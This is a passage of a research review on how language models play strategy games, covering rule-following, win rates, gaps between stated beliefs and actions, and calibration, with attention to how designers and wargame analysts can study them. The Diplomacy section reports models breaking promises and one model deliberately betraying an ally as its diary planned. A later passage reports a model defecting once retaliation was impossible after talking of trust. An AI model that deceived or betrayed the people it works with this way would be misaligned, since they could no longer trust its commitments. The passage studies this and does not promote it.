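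The rates of 1% to 9% in *Age of LLM* come from models only a few months older. The menu probably explains much of the difference, but hidden information and the demand for three orders at once may also contribute. Measuring the menu's effect would require running the same models in the same game with and without it. A designer can do this on a small scale by withholding the menu in some test games and recording which rule each rejected action breaks. If most rejections involve one rule, the designer should check how the rulebook words it before blaming the models.

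## Whether legal play is good play

A list of legal actions keeps a model within the rules but doesn't ensure that it chooses well. In the merchants' game, Reed could wait in port for ten turns without making an illegal move. A designer testing a new grain price would learn nothing about its effect from such games, because a merchant who never buys grain plays the same way at any price.

Weak play doesn't always invalidate a test. *RuleSmith* tuned rules with weak players, and those rules still gave roughly even results when people played each other. The risk is greatest when the players don't use the part of the game that the designer changed, or when one player's mistakes change the situation the others face.

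### A new game, with predictions made in advance

In *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) tested low-cost models on hexfolk, a two-player strategy game. Lucca wrote the game in November 2026, so it could not have been in the models' training data. Each player starts with a capital city, one warrior and 5 stars, the game's money. Cities produce stars, which buy units, technologies, roads and walls. A player wins by capturing the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds. Both players see the whole map, and combat involves no luck.

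A player can take several actions in a turn, one per decision, and finishes by choosing "end turn". If an answer is illegal or unreadable, or if none arrives within 60 seconds, the harness ends the turn without retrying.

Lucca preregistered the study by recording the questions and expected answers before running the games, which makes it harder to drop an awkward result or present a surprise as expected. The test games used maps that Lucca had kept out of development, and each pair of players played every map from both sides. Lucca called one player better only if the 95% intervals for the two win rates did not overlap.

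The first two models were Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, both small. In the free version, the model wrote its own action. In the restricted version, it chose a number from a list of the legal actions, and the software accepted nothing else. Lucca expected 10–50% of the free answers to be invalid and the restricted models to beat a player that picks legal actions at random.

Both expectations were wrong. In the free version's games against random play and a short script, 2,966 of Llama's 3,026 decisions were invalid, as were 2,983 of Ministral's 3,032. Many of the invalid decisions were attempts to train a unit in an occupied city, although the prompt included the rule against it. Because each invalid answer ended the turn, both models did almost nothing for 30 rounds and lost every one of these games.

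The restricted models never made an invalid move, but they also lost most of their games to random play:

| Player, restricted to legal moves | Wins–losses–draws against random play | Wins–losses–draws against a short script |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 1–47–2 | 0–50–0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5–37–8 | 0–50–0 |
| Gemini Decision | 40–9–1 | 0–50–0 |
| Nimble Decision | 50–0–0 | 20–27–3 |

The script is a priority list of a few lines, such as capturing what it can, making winning attacks and keeping units at its cities. Restricted Ministral even lost 10 of 50 games to the free version of itself, which rarely managed a move.

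The other two hosted players are decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Both beat random play, but neither did better than the script. Nimble won 20 games to the script's 27, so it could be weaker than the script or equal to it. Lucca's budget did not cover frontier models, so the results don't show how well they play. A search program that uses no language model and takes about 0.06 seconds per move beat the script in 95% of 200 games.

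### Turns that end too early

Apart from ending the turn, restricted Llama took 0.9 actions per turn and Ministral took 0.4. The random player took 2.8 in the same games. A player that takes *a* other actions per turn chooses "end turn" 1/(*a* + 1) of the time, which is about 52% for Llama and 26% for the random player. The random player keeps acting because "end turn" is only one option on its list, so it spreads out and spends its money by accident.

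Llama ended its turns with a median of 20 unspent stars and Ministral with 32, compared with 6 for the random player. If a designer halved the price of a unit, games between such models would probably change very little, because a shortage of stars isn't what limits them.

Short turns are only part of the explanation. Lucca also ran Qwen 2.5 7B on a local computer. The model took 2.7 actions per turn, nearly as many as the random player, but won 15 games against it, lost 20 and drew 15.

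"End turn" always came last in the list, so Lucca ran another 100 games against random play with the list shuffled at every decision, using local copies of Llama and Qwen. Llama chose "end turn" 40% of the time, barely changed from 38%, while Qwen chose it 47% of the time, up from 27%. Llama won 9 of 50 games, up from 2, and Qwen won 11, down from 15.

Lucca concludes that the order of the listed actions is not why the models lose. The evidence supports this well for Qwen but less well for Llama, whose play was no longer distinguishable from random once the list was shuffled. Llama also chose the first option in more than 60% of its decisions whether or not the list was shuffled, compared with about 25% if its choices were spread evenly. Listing actions in a fixed order therefore determines some of the moves a model like Llama makes.

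### Finding the move without winning the game

Stronger models have subtler problems. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, tested 12 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their benchmark, XiangqiBench, has 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the side to move can force checkmate in 3 to 11 moves, counting both sides. Each model played the winning side of every position three times against a strong chess engine. In the main setting, the model saw the board and every legal move on each turn.

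Gemini won 79 of its 357 games (22%), GPT-5.5 won 9%, Qwen 3.7 Max 6% and Claude Opus 4.7 5%. Gemini won 46 of the positions at least once but only 7 in all three games, so a single game is weak evidence of whether a model can win a position.

The models found good first moves much more often than they won. Gemini began with the engine's preferred move in 45% of its games. Across all 12 models, games that began with the engine's preferred move ended in a win 14% of the time, and games that began with another move almost never did. The winning side needs five correct moves in a typical position. A player that finds each one 80% of the time, independently, would win 33% of such games (0.8⁵). Testing a model on single moves from a few positions therefore overstates how well it will play a whole game.

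A bug made the harness report "no check" after every move, even when a king was in check. The moves and results were still valid, but the models might have played better and scored somewhat higher with the correct information.

### Why checking a line does not predict the opponent

The models could try out a sequence of up to eight moves on a copy of the board, using a tool that reported whether each move was legal and what position followed. Of the 6,749 sequences the tool accepted, 2,178 (32%) stopped on an illegal move. One-move sequences were legal 96% of the time, those of three or four moves 48%, and longer ones 37%. The harness listed legal moves only for the current position, so the list had probably made the models seem better at following the board a few moves ahead than they are.

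A fully legal sequence can also differ from the real game, because the model writes the opponent's moves as well as its own. In 1,677 cases, a model tried out a legal sequence and then played its first move on the real board. In 826 of them (49%), the engine's reply differed from the one the model had assumed, so the rest of the sequence no longer applied to the game. Chai and colleagues point out that the assumed replies weren't necessarily bad, since several defences can be equally good.

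A forced win has to work against every reply. Suppose the opponent has four possible replies to each of the attacker's first two moves, and the attacker should give checkmate on the third. There are 4 × 4 = 16 sequences to check, and the harness normally allowed one per turn. In symbols, a careful player chooses the move *a* with the best worst case:

value = maxₐ min_b V(*a*, *b*)

Here *b* is the opponent's reply and V is the value of the resulting position. When the model writes out a sequence of moves, it replaces the minimum over all replies with one guess. Lucca's search program avoids relying on one guess by playing each promising action forward against two scripted opponents and scoring it by the worse result. A model that plans one side of a wargame has the same problem, because it tests its plan against its own prediction of the adversary.

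Even so, the tool helped. Chai and colleagues fixed the bug and reran the two strongest models on positions each had already won at least once. Gemini won 48% of these games with the tool and 33% without it, while GPT-5.5 won 40% with it and 25% without it. Only GPT-5.5's difference was statistically significant. The version without the tool also lacked the commands for viewing the board and listing moves, but both models hardly ever used those.

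### Partners and rivals

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a shared score of up to 25. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, in teams of two to five. The harness always listed the legal moves.

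The best models averaged 15 to 18 points, well above GPT-4-turbo, which had scored roughly half the maximum. Experienced people score about 18 to 23, and the best specialised programs score above 23. Models that don't reason at length before answering averaged under 10.

A legal hint can be useless if it tells a partner something they already know. The models gave such hints when the prompt left out what their partners knew. In the setting that gave the models the most help, the engine worked out what every hint implied about each card. When the models had to keep their own notes, o3's average score fell by 1.2 points, and those of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by about 3.7.

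One player's strength also changes the result for the others. In the note-keeping version, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points and teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok 3 Mini raised the team's score by about 1.7 points.

Müller and Müller (2026) ran 242 games of *Cattle Trade* with seven low-cost models and three scripted players. In each game, four players collect sets of animal cards through auctions and private offers, which may consist entirely of worthless money cards. Fewer than 1% of each model's answers had format errors, but a script that tracks cards and money ranked above six of the seven models. Only Gemini 3 Flash was clearly better than all three scripts.

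The models made some basic mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite challenged a rival for a goose when it had no money, so the smallest possible counteroffer would beat it. Several models bid more than they had, which the scripts never did. DeepSeek V3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else bid.

Müller and Müller list such bidding spirals among the failures that the scripts avoid, but their figures make this less clear. Between 59% and 67% of the scripts' bids also raised the script's own standing bid, partly because an auction ends only when everyone passes in the same round. Overspending is a clearer weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite spent 1,193 coins per completed set, compared with 600 to 750 for the best players.

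The winning bidder pays the player selling the card. One reckless bidder can therefore make its rivals rich, and a designer might mistake their success for an effect of the auction rules. All seven models played with low reasoning effort, so they may do better at a higher setting.

### Memory or reasoning

A model may play a famous game well because it has read about that game, which wouldn't help it play a designer's new one. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) tested for this by rewording tic-tac-toe and Nim without changing the underlying games.

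In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe in disguise, because the numbers fit into a square where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30. Another presents the game as crossing a river of width 15 in exactly three jumps. The table shows how often six of the nine models chose an optimal move, excluding positions where every move was equally good.

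| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Numbers to 15 | Numbers to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 100% | 99.5% | 99% |
| GLM-5.2 | 96% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96% | 99% | 99% | 70% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 95% | 100% | 99% | 72% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88% | 89% | 79% | 84% |

Rada and Lisý tested models on a variant of Nim in which players take stones from piles and whoever takes the last stone loses. They also disguised the game, replacing the piles with lamps to dim, piles that players build up, and characters escaping across a grid. The three strongest models played perfectly or nearly perfectly in every version, which suggests that they weren't relying on remembered boards.

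The test can't fully separate memory from reasoning, because a model that recognises the game behind the disguise can still use what it remembers. Gemini 3.1 Pro named tic-tac-toe in at least 83% of its reasoning summaries for every version. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's results are better evidence of reasoning, because it named the game in only 26% of its summaries for the numbers-to-30 version and still chose a best move 99% of the time. It may, however, have recognised the game without naming it.

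The river story also shows that wording alone can change how well a cheaper model plays. A designer who rewrites a rulebook and changes a rule at the same time could mistake the effect of one change for that of the other. Even GPT-5.4 produced more than four times as much output per move on the story as on ordinary tic-tac-toe.

### What a win rate says

The same three strong models each won all ten of their Connect Four games against random play. Against a tree search that ran 5,000 simulations per move, each won none of ten. Beating random play shows only that a model can exploit aimless moves, but losing to it is a clear warning of poor play. Ten games is a small sample, so a model that wins none of them could still have a true win rate of up to 28%.

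A weaker opponent can be a harder test of whether a model plays legally. In tic-tac-toe, GPT-OSS 120B failed to give a legal answer in 23 of 100 games against tree search, but in only 8 against a perfect player. Rada and Lisý suggest that the search program's occasional mistakes led to less familiar positions.

*BotzoneBench* (2026) tests models against programs ranked by strength. Level 0 plays at random, and each higher level typically beats the one below in 70% to 90% of games. A model moves up when it wins at least half its games at a level, not counting draws. Because the programs stay the same, researchers can compare next year's models with this year's.

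Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached level 4 or 5 in five of the eight games. In chess, it won no games at level 1, and GPT-5.2 won none at level 2. The levels aren't comparable between games, and the chess programs are far apart in strength. The smallest model, Qwen3-7B, followed the rules but did not get past random play in five of the eight games. Lucca's result for small models is therefore not specific to hexfolk.

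Tournaments between models give only relative rankings. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models as of February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in chess, nearly 400 rating points ahead of GPT-5.2. In two-player poker, GPT-5.2 came first and Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost money overall. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine poker opponents, but it ranked third because it won large amounts from some of them. With different opponents, it might have ranked lower.

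For a game meant for people, the most relevant results come from play against people, as in *RuleSmith*, though those results depend on how experienced the human players are.

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect play in *GENSTRAT*'s solved betting games is both the newest and the best result from a frontier model. But those games are much shorter and simpler than a strategy game or a wargame, and neither XiangqiBench nor Game Arena included GPT-6 Astra. A designer can check a new model with little effort by having it play the actual game against a random player and against a script of a few lines, and by noting which actions it never uses.

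## Whether the models act on what they believe and say

A win rate doesn't show why a player lost. Suppose that in the merchants' game, Slate sells grain at East Port every second turn, which lowers the price there. Reed could miss the pattern, or notice it and still arrive on the wrong turn. It could also write a sound argument for sailing to North Port and then sail east, or promise Slate to stay away from East Port and go there anyway.

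A model that avoids one of these failures can still have another. The difference between them matters most to people who want to know why a player acted. Analysts question the players after a wargame, and a language model always answers. It often also writes out its reasoning before it moves. Analysts can read this text as a record of motives only if it reflects what produced the move.

### Reading a belief from a model's activity

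Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, followed the path from observation to belief to action in three kinds of game. Each game hides something that the player has to infer:

- In repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time, round after round. The prompt lists the payoffs and all past choices. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate.
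- In Generalized Kuhn Poker, three players bet on who holds the highest card from a deck of 20. The other players' cards are hidden.
- In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and they then vote on who doesn't know the word.

The main models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, all from 2024 or 2025. The models were prompted to give only an action, without written reasoning.

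The researchers measured beliefs in two ways. A *verbal probe* simply asks the model, for instance, how likely the opponent is to play A. An *internal probe* looks for the same estimate in the model's activity. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded one layer's list just before the model answered, in thousands of games where they knew the hidden fact. They then fitted a simple formula to predict that fact:

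prediction = W·h + b

Here h is the list of numbers, and W and b are weights and constants that the fitting procedure finds. For the matrix games, the researchers used 65% of 4,000 games for fitting, 15% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. If the formula predicts the hidden fact in games it was not fitted to, the model's activity contains that fact in a form that is easy to read out. Sobotka and colleagues call this an internal belief. Successful prediction doesn't show that the model uses the fact.

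A probe might also make the inference itself instead of reading it from the model. To check, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula directly to the payoffs and past choices in the prompt. This formula did no better than chance at identifying which of two described types of opponent the model faced, so the model must have done much of the inference on that task. But the formula came close to the internal probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which takes little more than counting past choices.

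### What a stated belief leaves out

Sobotka and colleagues call the distance between the hidden fact and the model's belief about it the *observation-belief gap*. Internal beliefs were closer to the truth than stated ones in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the model's internal activity. A player that describes its opponent poorly may therefore have better information than it reports, and interviewing it would not reveal this.

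The internal beliefs also had limits. When the prompt described how often each type of opponent plays A, the probes for the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When these frequencies also depended on the kind of round, accuracy fell below 65%. The opponent's first and latest choices were the easiest to recover from Llama's activity, and those in the middle were the hardest.

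The models' beliefs also became less responsive to new evidence as games went on. In one prompt, one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the other plays it 63% of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing A once should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25, which raises its probability from 50% to 69%. The researchers correlated the changes in the models' beliefs with the changes Bayes' rule requires. By round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation for internal beliefs had fallen below half its starting value. After a long game, a model's account of an opponent may rely too much on old evidence.

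### A correct belief and the wrong action

The *belief-action gap* is the failure to turn a belief into the action that it supports. One of the study's prompts gives the model these payoffs:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

Suppose the opponent plays A 60% of the time and the model estimates this perfectly. Its expected payoffs are:

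- for A: 0.6 × 3.7 + 0.4 × 9.1 = 5.86
- for B: 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 4.2 = 6.78

The model should play B. If it plays A, it gives up 0.92 points a round on average, although its belief is exactly right.

Across 1,000 such games with random payoffs, the best response to the internal belief would have had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The researchers scored a model's play by the probabilities it assigned to the two actions, so a game can count towards the 95% even if the model favoured the better action. In the example, a model that gives B a 90% probability has an expected payoff of 6.69 rather than 6.78, so this game would count.

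Llama's play achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement in payoff over random play. If the stakes were equal in every game, that would be like choosing the better action about two times in three. Acting on its internal belief would have achieved 96.2% of the remaining improvement.

The researchers found the same pattern when they used the models' stated beliefs, which involve no probe. A sceptic could doubt the probe results alone, because the belief in this test is the opponent's frequency of playing A, which a probe can nearly compute by counting. The conclusion also held when the researchers scored only each model's preferred action.

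Part of the problem was that Llama preferred the letter A. When the better action was called A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%. When the better action was called B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. Designers can shuffle the labels so that this habit doesn't favour the same action in every game, but the model will still make the errors. If such a model says it chose A out of caution or ambition, its preference for the letter may explain the choice better.

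To test whether internal beliefs influence actions, the researchers shifted the model's internal activity in the direction that the probe associates with a different opponent. In the matrix games, this moved the model's choices towards those it makes against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the belief has some influence, but not much. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the choices more but did not consistently raise payoffs.

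Choosing a good action doesn't prove that a model has worked out what kind of opponent it faces, either. In the version where the two types of opponent differed only in their payoffs, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, even though the probes were least accurate at identifying the type in that version. The researchers suggest that the model responded directly to the past choices and payoffs.

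The gap is narrower in a newer model. For GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, the best response to its stated belief would have earned a higher payoff than the action it chose in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. It still had a letter preference, this time for B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, mostly lost the preference, but the payoff comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini. Because adding one action made such a difference, good results in the smallest games are weak evidence about a wargame with dozens of options.

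### Predicting a pattern without playing it

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 predicted its partner's choices in the concert game but didn't act on those predictions. They call the game by its older name, Battle of the Sexes. It is usually called Bach or Stravinsky, as in the 2026 textbook by Van Duijn and colleagues. The result was already in a May 2023 preprint of the same title, so it describes the original GPT-4.

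If both players choose the first option, GPT-4 gets 10 points and its partner gets 7. If both choose the second, the points are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets any. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so the researchers scripted a partner that alternates between the options, starting with the one that gives GPT-4 more points.

Over ten rounds, a player that takes turns with this partner earns 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85 points. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, which earns 5 × 10 = 50 points. It did so under different labels, cover stories and units of payoff. When the researchers changed which option had the higher payoff for GPT-4, it switched to that option and kept choosing it.

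They then asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next choice. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards when it was playing, and from round 3 when it was watching two others play. GPT-4 therefore recognised the pattern but did not act on it. An analyst who saw only its moves could not have told whether it was stubborn or had missed the pattern.

Changing the prompt largely fixed the problem. When GPT-4 had to predict its partner's choice and think through the possible outcomes before choosing, it began to alternate in round 5. The researchers also had 195 people play against GPT-4 with or without this prompt. Those who played against the version with the prompt coordinated with it more often, scored higher, and were more likely to think their partner was human.

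This seems to conflict with Sobotka and colleagues' finding that a belief in the prompt doesn't reliably improve play. One possible reason is that Akata and colleagues' prompt also asked for the outcomes of each choice, which is the step from belief to action. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 had to answer with a single letter. A current model that reasons before it answers may compare the outcomes without being asked.

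Later studies show a wide range of results in the same game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of its repeated games and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained mostly uncoordinated. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including two versions of this one. The models coordinated between 62% and 85% of the time, averaged over six games. One of the six is Matching Pennies, where one player wins by not coordinating, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean better play.

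These rates don't show whether the gap between prediction and action has closed. A model that fails to coordinate may have predicted its partner's move wrongly, or predicted it correctly and failed to act on it. Testing this in a current model would take one extra question per round, asking what it expects its partner to do.

### From reasoning to decision

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compares models' written reasoning with their decisions, and their decisions with their actions, in Texas Hold'em poker. The same model played all four seats at a table, and the models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

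In poker, a player's *equity* is roughly its chance of winning the pot. The *pot odds* are the cost of calling (staying in) divided by the size of the pot after the call. If a call costs 10 chips and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167, so a player with a better than 16.7% chance of winning gains on average by calling. Wang estimated the true equity at each decision with 500 simulated deals.

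To compare decisions with actions, Wang asked the models to write their decision on a labelled line and then give the action in JSON. Wang also tried a program that ignores the label and searches the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise".

| Model | Action differs from the labelled decision | Answers with a readable label | Action differs from the decision found in free text | Answers with a readable phrase |
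|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 95% | 26.4% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 100% | 22.0% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | 62% | too few to measure | 0.7% |

The two methods differ so much because a player weighing its options mentions actions it later rejects, and the program takes the last matching phrase, which is often the wrong one. Parsing errors therefore caused most of the apparent 22–26% inconsistency. Researchers who report that a model's actions contradict its stated intentions have to show how they identified those intentions.

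The low rates are reassuring, but they measure only whether the model repeats a word it wrote in the labelled line immediately before acting. That is much easier than carrying out a plan from three turns earlier. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate also excludes the 38% of answers that had no readable label.

To compare reasoning with decisions, Wang asked for four lines: the equity, the pot odds, a rule and the decision. The rule was to fold if the equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise. In one hand, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42, pot odds of 0.167 and the correct rule. The equity was 0.253 above the pot odds, so the rule required a raise. Haiku decided to call, explaining that the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents" didn't justify raising.

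Haiku misapplied the rule like this in 11.3% of its decisions and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 3.1%. These figures may be too low, because Wang looked for misapplied rules only among decisions that differed from the simulation's recommended action. In all but one of Haiku's 218 cases, its decision was more cautious than the rule. In a further test, Haiku's rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8% when it was told to apply the rule mechanically.

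Wang concludes that the models' decisions often don't follow from their own reasoning. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it seem, because the prompt supplied the rule word for word. The rule is also crude. When a player can stay in for free, the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning, which few good players would do. Haiku may have acted on the reasoning in its remark about marginal strength, and written the four lines only because it had to.

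The finding about caution has a related weakness. A player told to raise can depart from the instruction only by doing something more cautious, so if the rule usually requires a raise, most departures will look cautious whatever causes them.

The experiment shows that a model can write down a rule and then not follow it. In a wargame, a model might state an aggressive doctrine and then choose a mild response, and the doctrine would be a poor explanation of the move. Wang suggests that a similar tendency towards caution could make models drift away from their assigned personalities, though the poker games didn't test this. A model's stated final decision is the safest guide to its move, but the reasons it writes before that decision need separate checking.

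### Promises and deeds

A model has to keep a promise to another player for longer than it has to stick to a labelled decision, and breaking the promise may be good strategy. In the Diplomacy harness, Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models that each played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o extracted promises from France's messages and sorted them into four types. Another copy compared each promise with France's next orders to determine whether France had kept it.

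On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. The rates depended heavily on the type of promise:

| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To attack together | To support another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
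| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most restrict their strategy, but incompetence could produce much the same pattern. A player can stay out of a conflict by leaving its units where they are, while supporting another unit requires exactly the right order. In the harness's main benchmark, the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders. Rejections at that rate can't explain failure rates above 60%, but the researchers also note that general-purpose models rarely issue support orders, and a model that promises support and then omits the order by mistake is counted as having broken its promise.

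The promises not to attack or interfere are better evidence about honesty, because breaking them usually takes a hostile order. Kimi-K2 broke these promises more than twice as often as Gemini did, though the two broke promises of joint attacks almost equally often.

The judge adds its own errors. The researchers checked it on 50 messages by running GPT-4o at three settings that vary how random its answers are. The judges agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

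κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges agreed 84% of the time, but a kappa of 0.5 implies that they would have agreed 68% of the time by chance, so they achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance. All three judges were GPT-4o, so a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently would count as agreement. Comparing its verdicts with people's would be a better test.

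The judge's instructions also count phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as possible promises. If France proposes a joint attack and the other player refuses, the judge may still count the proposal as a promise that France broke. In simple cases, the harness could skip the judge at the second step, because the engine's log already records whether, for example, France attacked Italy.

Even when a broken promise is correctly identified, France may have lied, changed its plan or written the wrong order. The harness collects text that could help distinguish these causes. After each round of negotiation, the model writes a private summary that includes its intentions and whether it means to keep its agreements. If France wrote there that it would support Italy but the order is missing, the likely cause is a mistake, while a plan to attack Italy makes deceit more likely. The published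 rates are based only on messages and orders, so they don't separate lies from mistakes or changes of plan.

In one of the researchers' case studies, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Italy withdraw its armies, and Italy complied. France later invaded anyway. Its diary described the move on Rome as a way to disrupt Italy and prepare for further expansion. The order matched the diary rather than the agreement, as one would expect from a deliberate betrayal. The diary is still only text, but it stated an intention shortly before the action, and statements of that kind predicted actions well in Wang's poker games.

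A kept promise can be just as hard to interpret. In Affonso's ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. The written reasoning of the Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation until round 9, then turned to strategy and defection. Before the last round, an analyst could easily have mistaken the talk of trust for a commitment to cooperate. A designer can test for such a commitment by including a round in which betrayal carries no penalty.

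## Whether the models know how sure they should be

A player can act on its beliefs and still fail because it is too sure of them. Suppose Reed is 90% sure that Slate will sail to North Port, so it heads for East Port to have the market there to itself. If predictions Reed is this sure of are right only half the time, its plans will fail far more often than it expects.

A player can be overconfident about a hidden fact, such as an opponent's cards or next move, or about its own chance of winning. People also call a player overconfident when it makes risky moves, but a risky move can be right if the player has judged the odds correctly.

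### Scoring a stated probability

When a player is *calibrated*, about 80% of the things it calls 80% likely turn out to be true. The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the thing is true and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. If Reed's predictions are right half the time:

- stating 90% scores 0.5 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.41
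- stating 50% scores 0.5 × (0.5 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

If a player states a probability *p* and the true probability is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a player does best by giving its best estimate of *q*. The second term depends on how unpredictable the event is, and good calibration can't reduce it.

On ordinary questions, the best recent models do well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of the one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite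 came last with 0.367.

A model's calibration also depends on how hard the question is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on their predictions of how long a person would live. Games with hidden information usually pose hard questions, so good scores on trivia don't show how a model will do in play.

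### A royal piece that moves in secret

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested this with a chess variant called Regent Chess. From its fourth turn, a player can secretly transfer royal status from its king to any other piece, and again 15 moves later. The transfer doesn't use the turn. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. The software logs every transfer, so a researcher can check afterwards which piece was royal at any moment.

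Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played 80 games against a simple program. On each turn it gave a move and, in the same answer, a list of squares where the opponent's royal piece might be, with a probability for each. Joshi looked at captures of pieces that the model had given a more than 50% chance of being royal. None of the 22 such captures in the first batch of games took the royal piece, and 1 of the 40 in the second batch did, for a total of 1 in 62.

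Across captures at all levels of confidence, the model's Brier score was 0.1445, worse than the 0.0203 for an even guess, which gives each of the opponent's remaining pieces the same probability. With ten pieces left, the even guess gives each one 10%, so capturing an ordinary piece gives it a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. A model that gave the same piece 70% has a squared error of 0.49. A few confident mistakes therefore account for about 99% of the difference between the two scores.

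Scoring the model's beliefs only when a piece is captured makes them look worse than they are over a whole game. Players mostly capture pieces that their opponent has left exposed, and an exposed piece is less likely to be the royal one. The even guess also ignores this, so it doesn't measure how hard the question was at that moment. The model's poor scores on captures still reflect poor calibration, because the exposure was visible on the board and a calibrated player would have lowered the probability that the piece was royal.

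Joshi also scored every square the model named on every turn, leaving out the opening moves, when the king must still be royal. The model again did worse than the even guess, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. Finding the royal piece may have been close to impossible against this opponent, since even a tracker with full access to the game's internal state did not reliably beat the even guess. The model erred by naming a likely square when it should have treated almost any piece as possibly royal.

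Flash-Lite's last place in *ConfidenceBench* raises the possibility that the chess result only restates a general weakness of this model. Joshi replies that a generally overconfident model would look bad everywhere, whereas here the errors were concentrated in confident captures. This reply is weak, because squaring the errors concentrates any overconfident player's score in its most confident mistakes. The results for other models are more useful, though the samples are small:

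| Model | Correct captures at over 50% confidence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 0.3–9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 7 of 24 | 15–49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, longer answers allowed | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4 of 8 | 22–79% |

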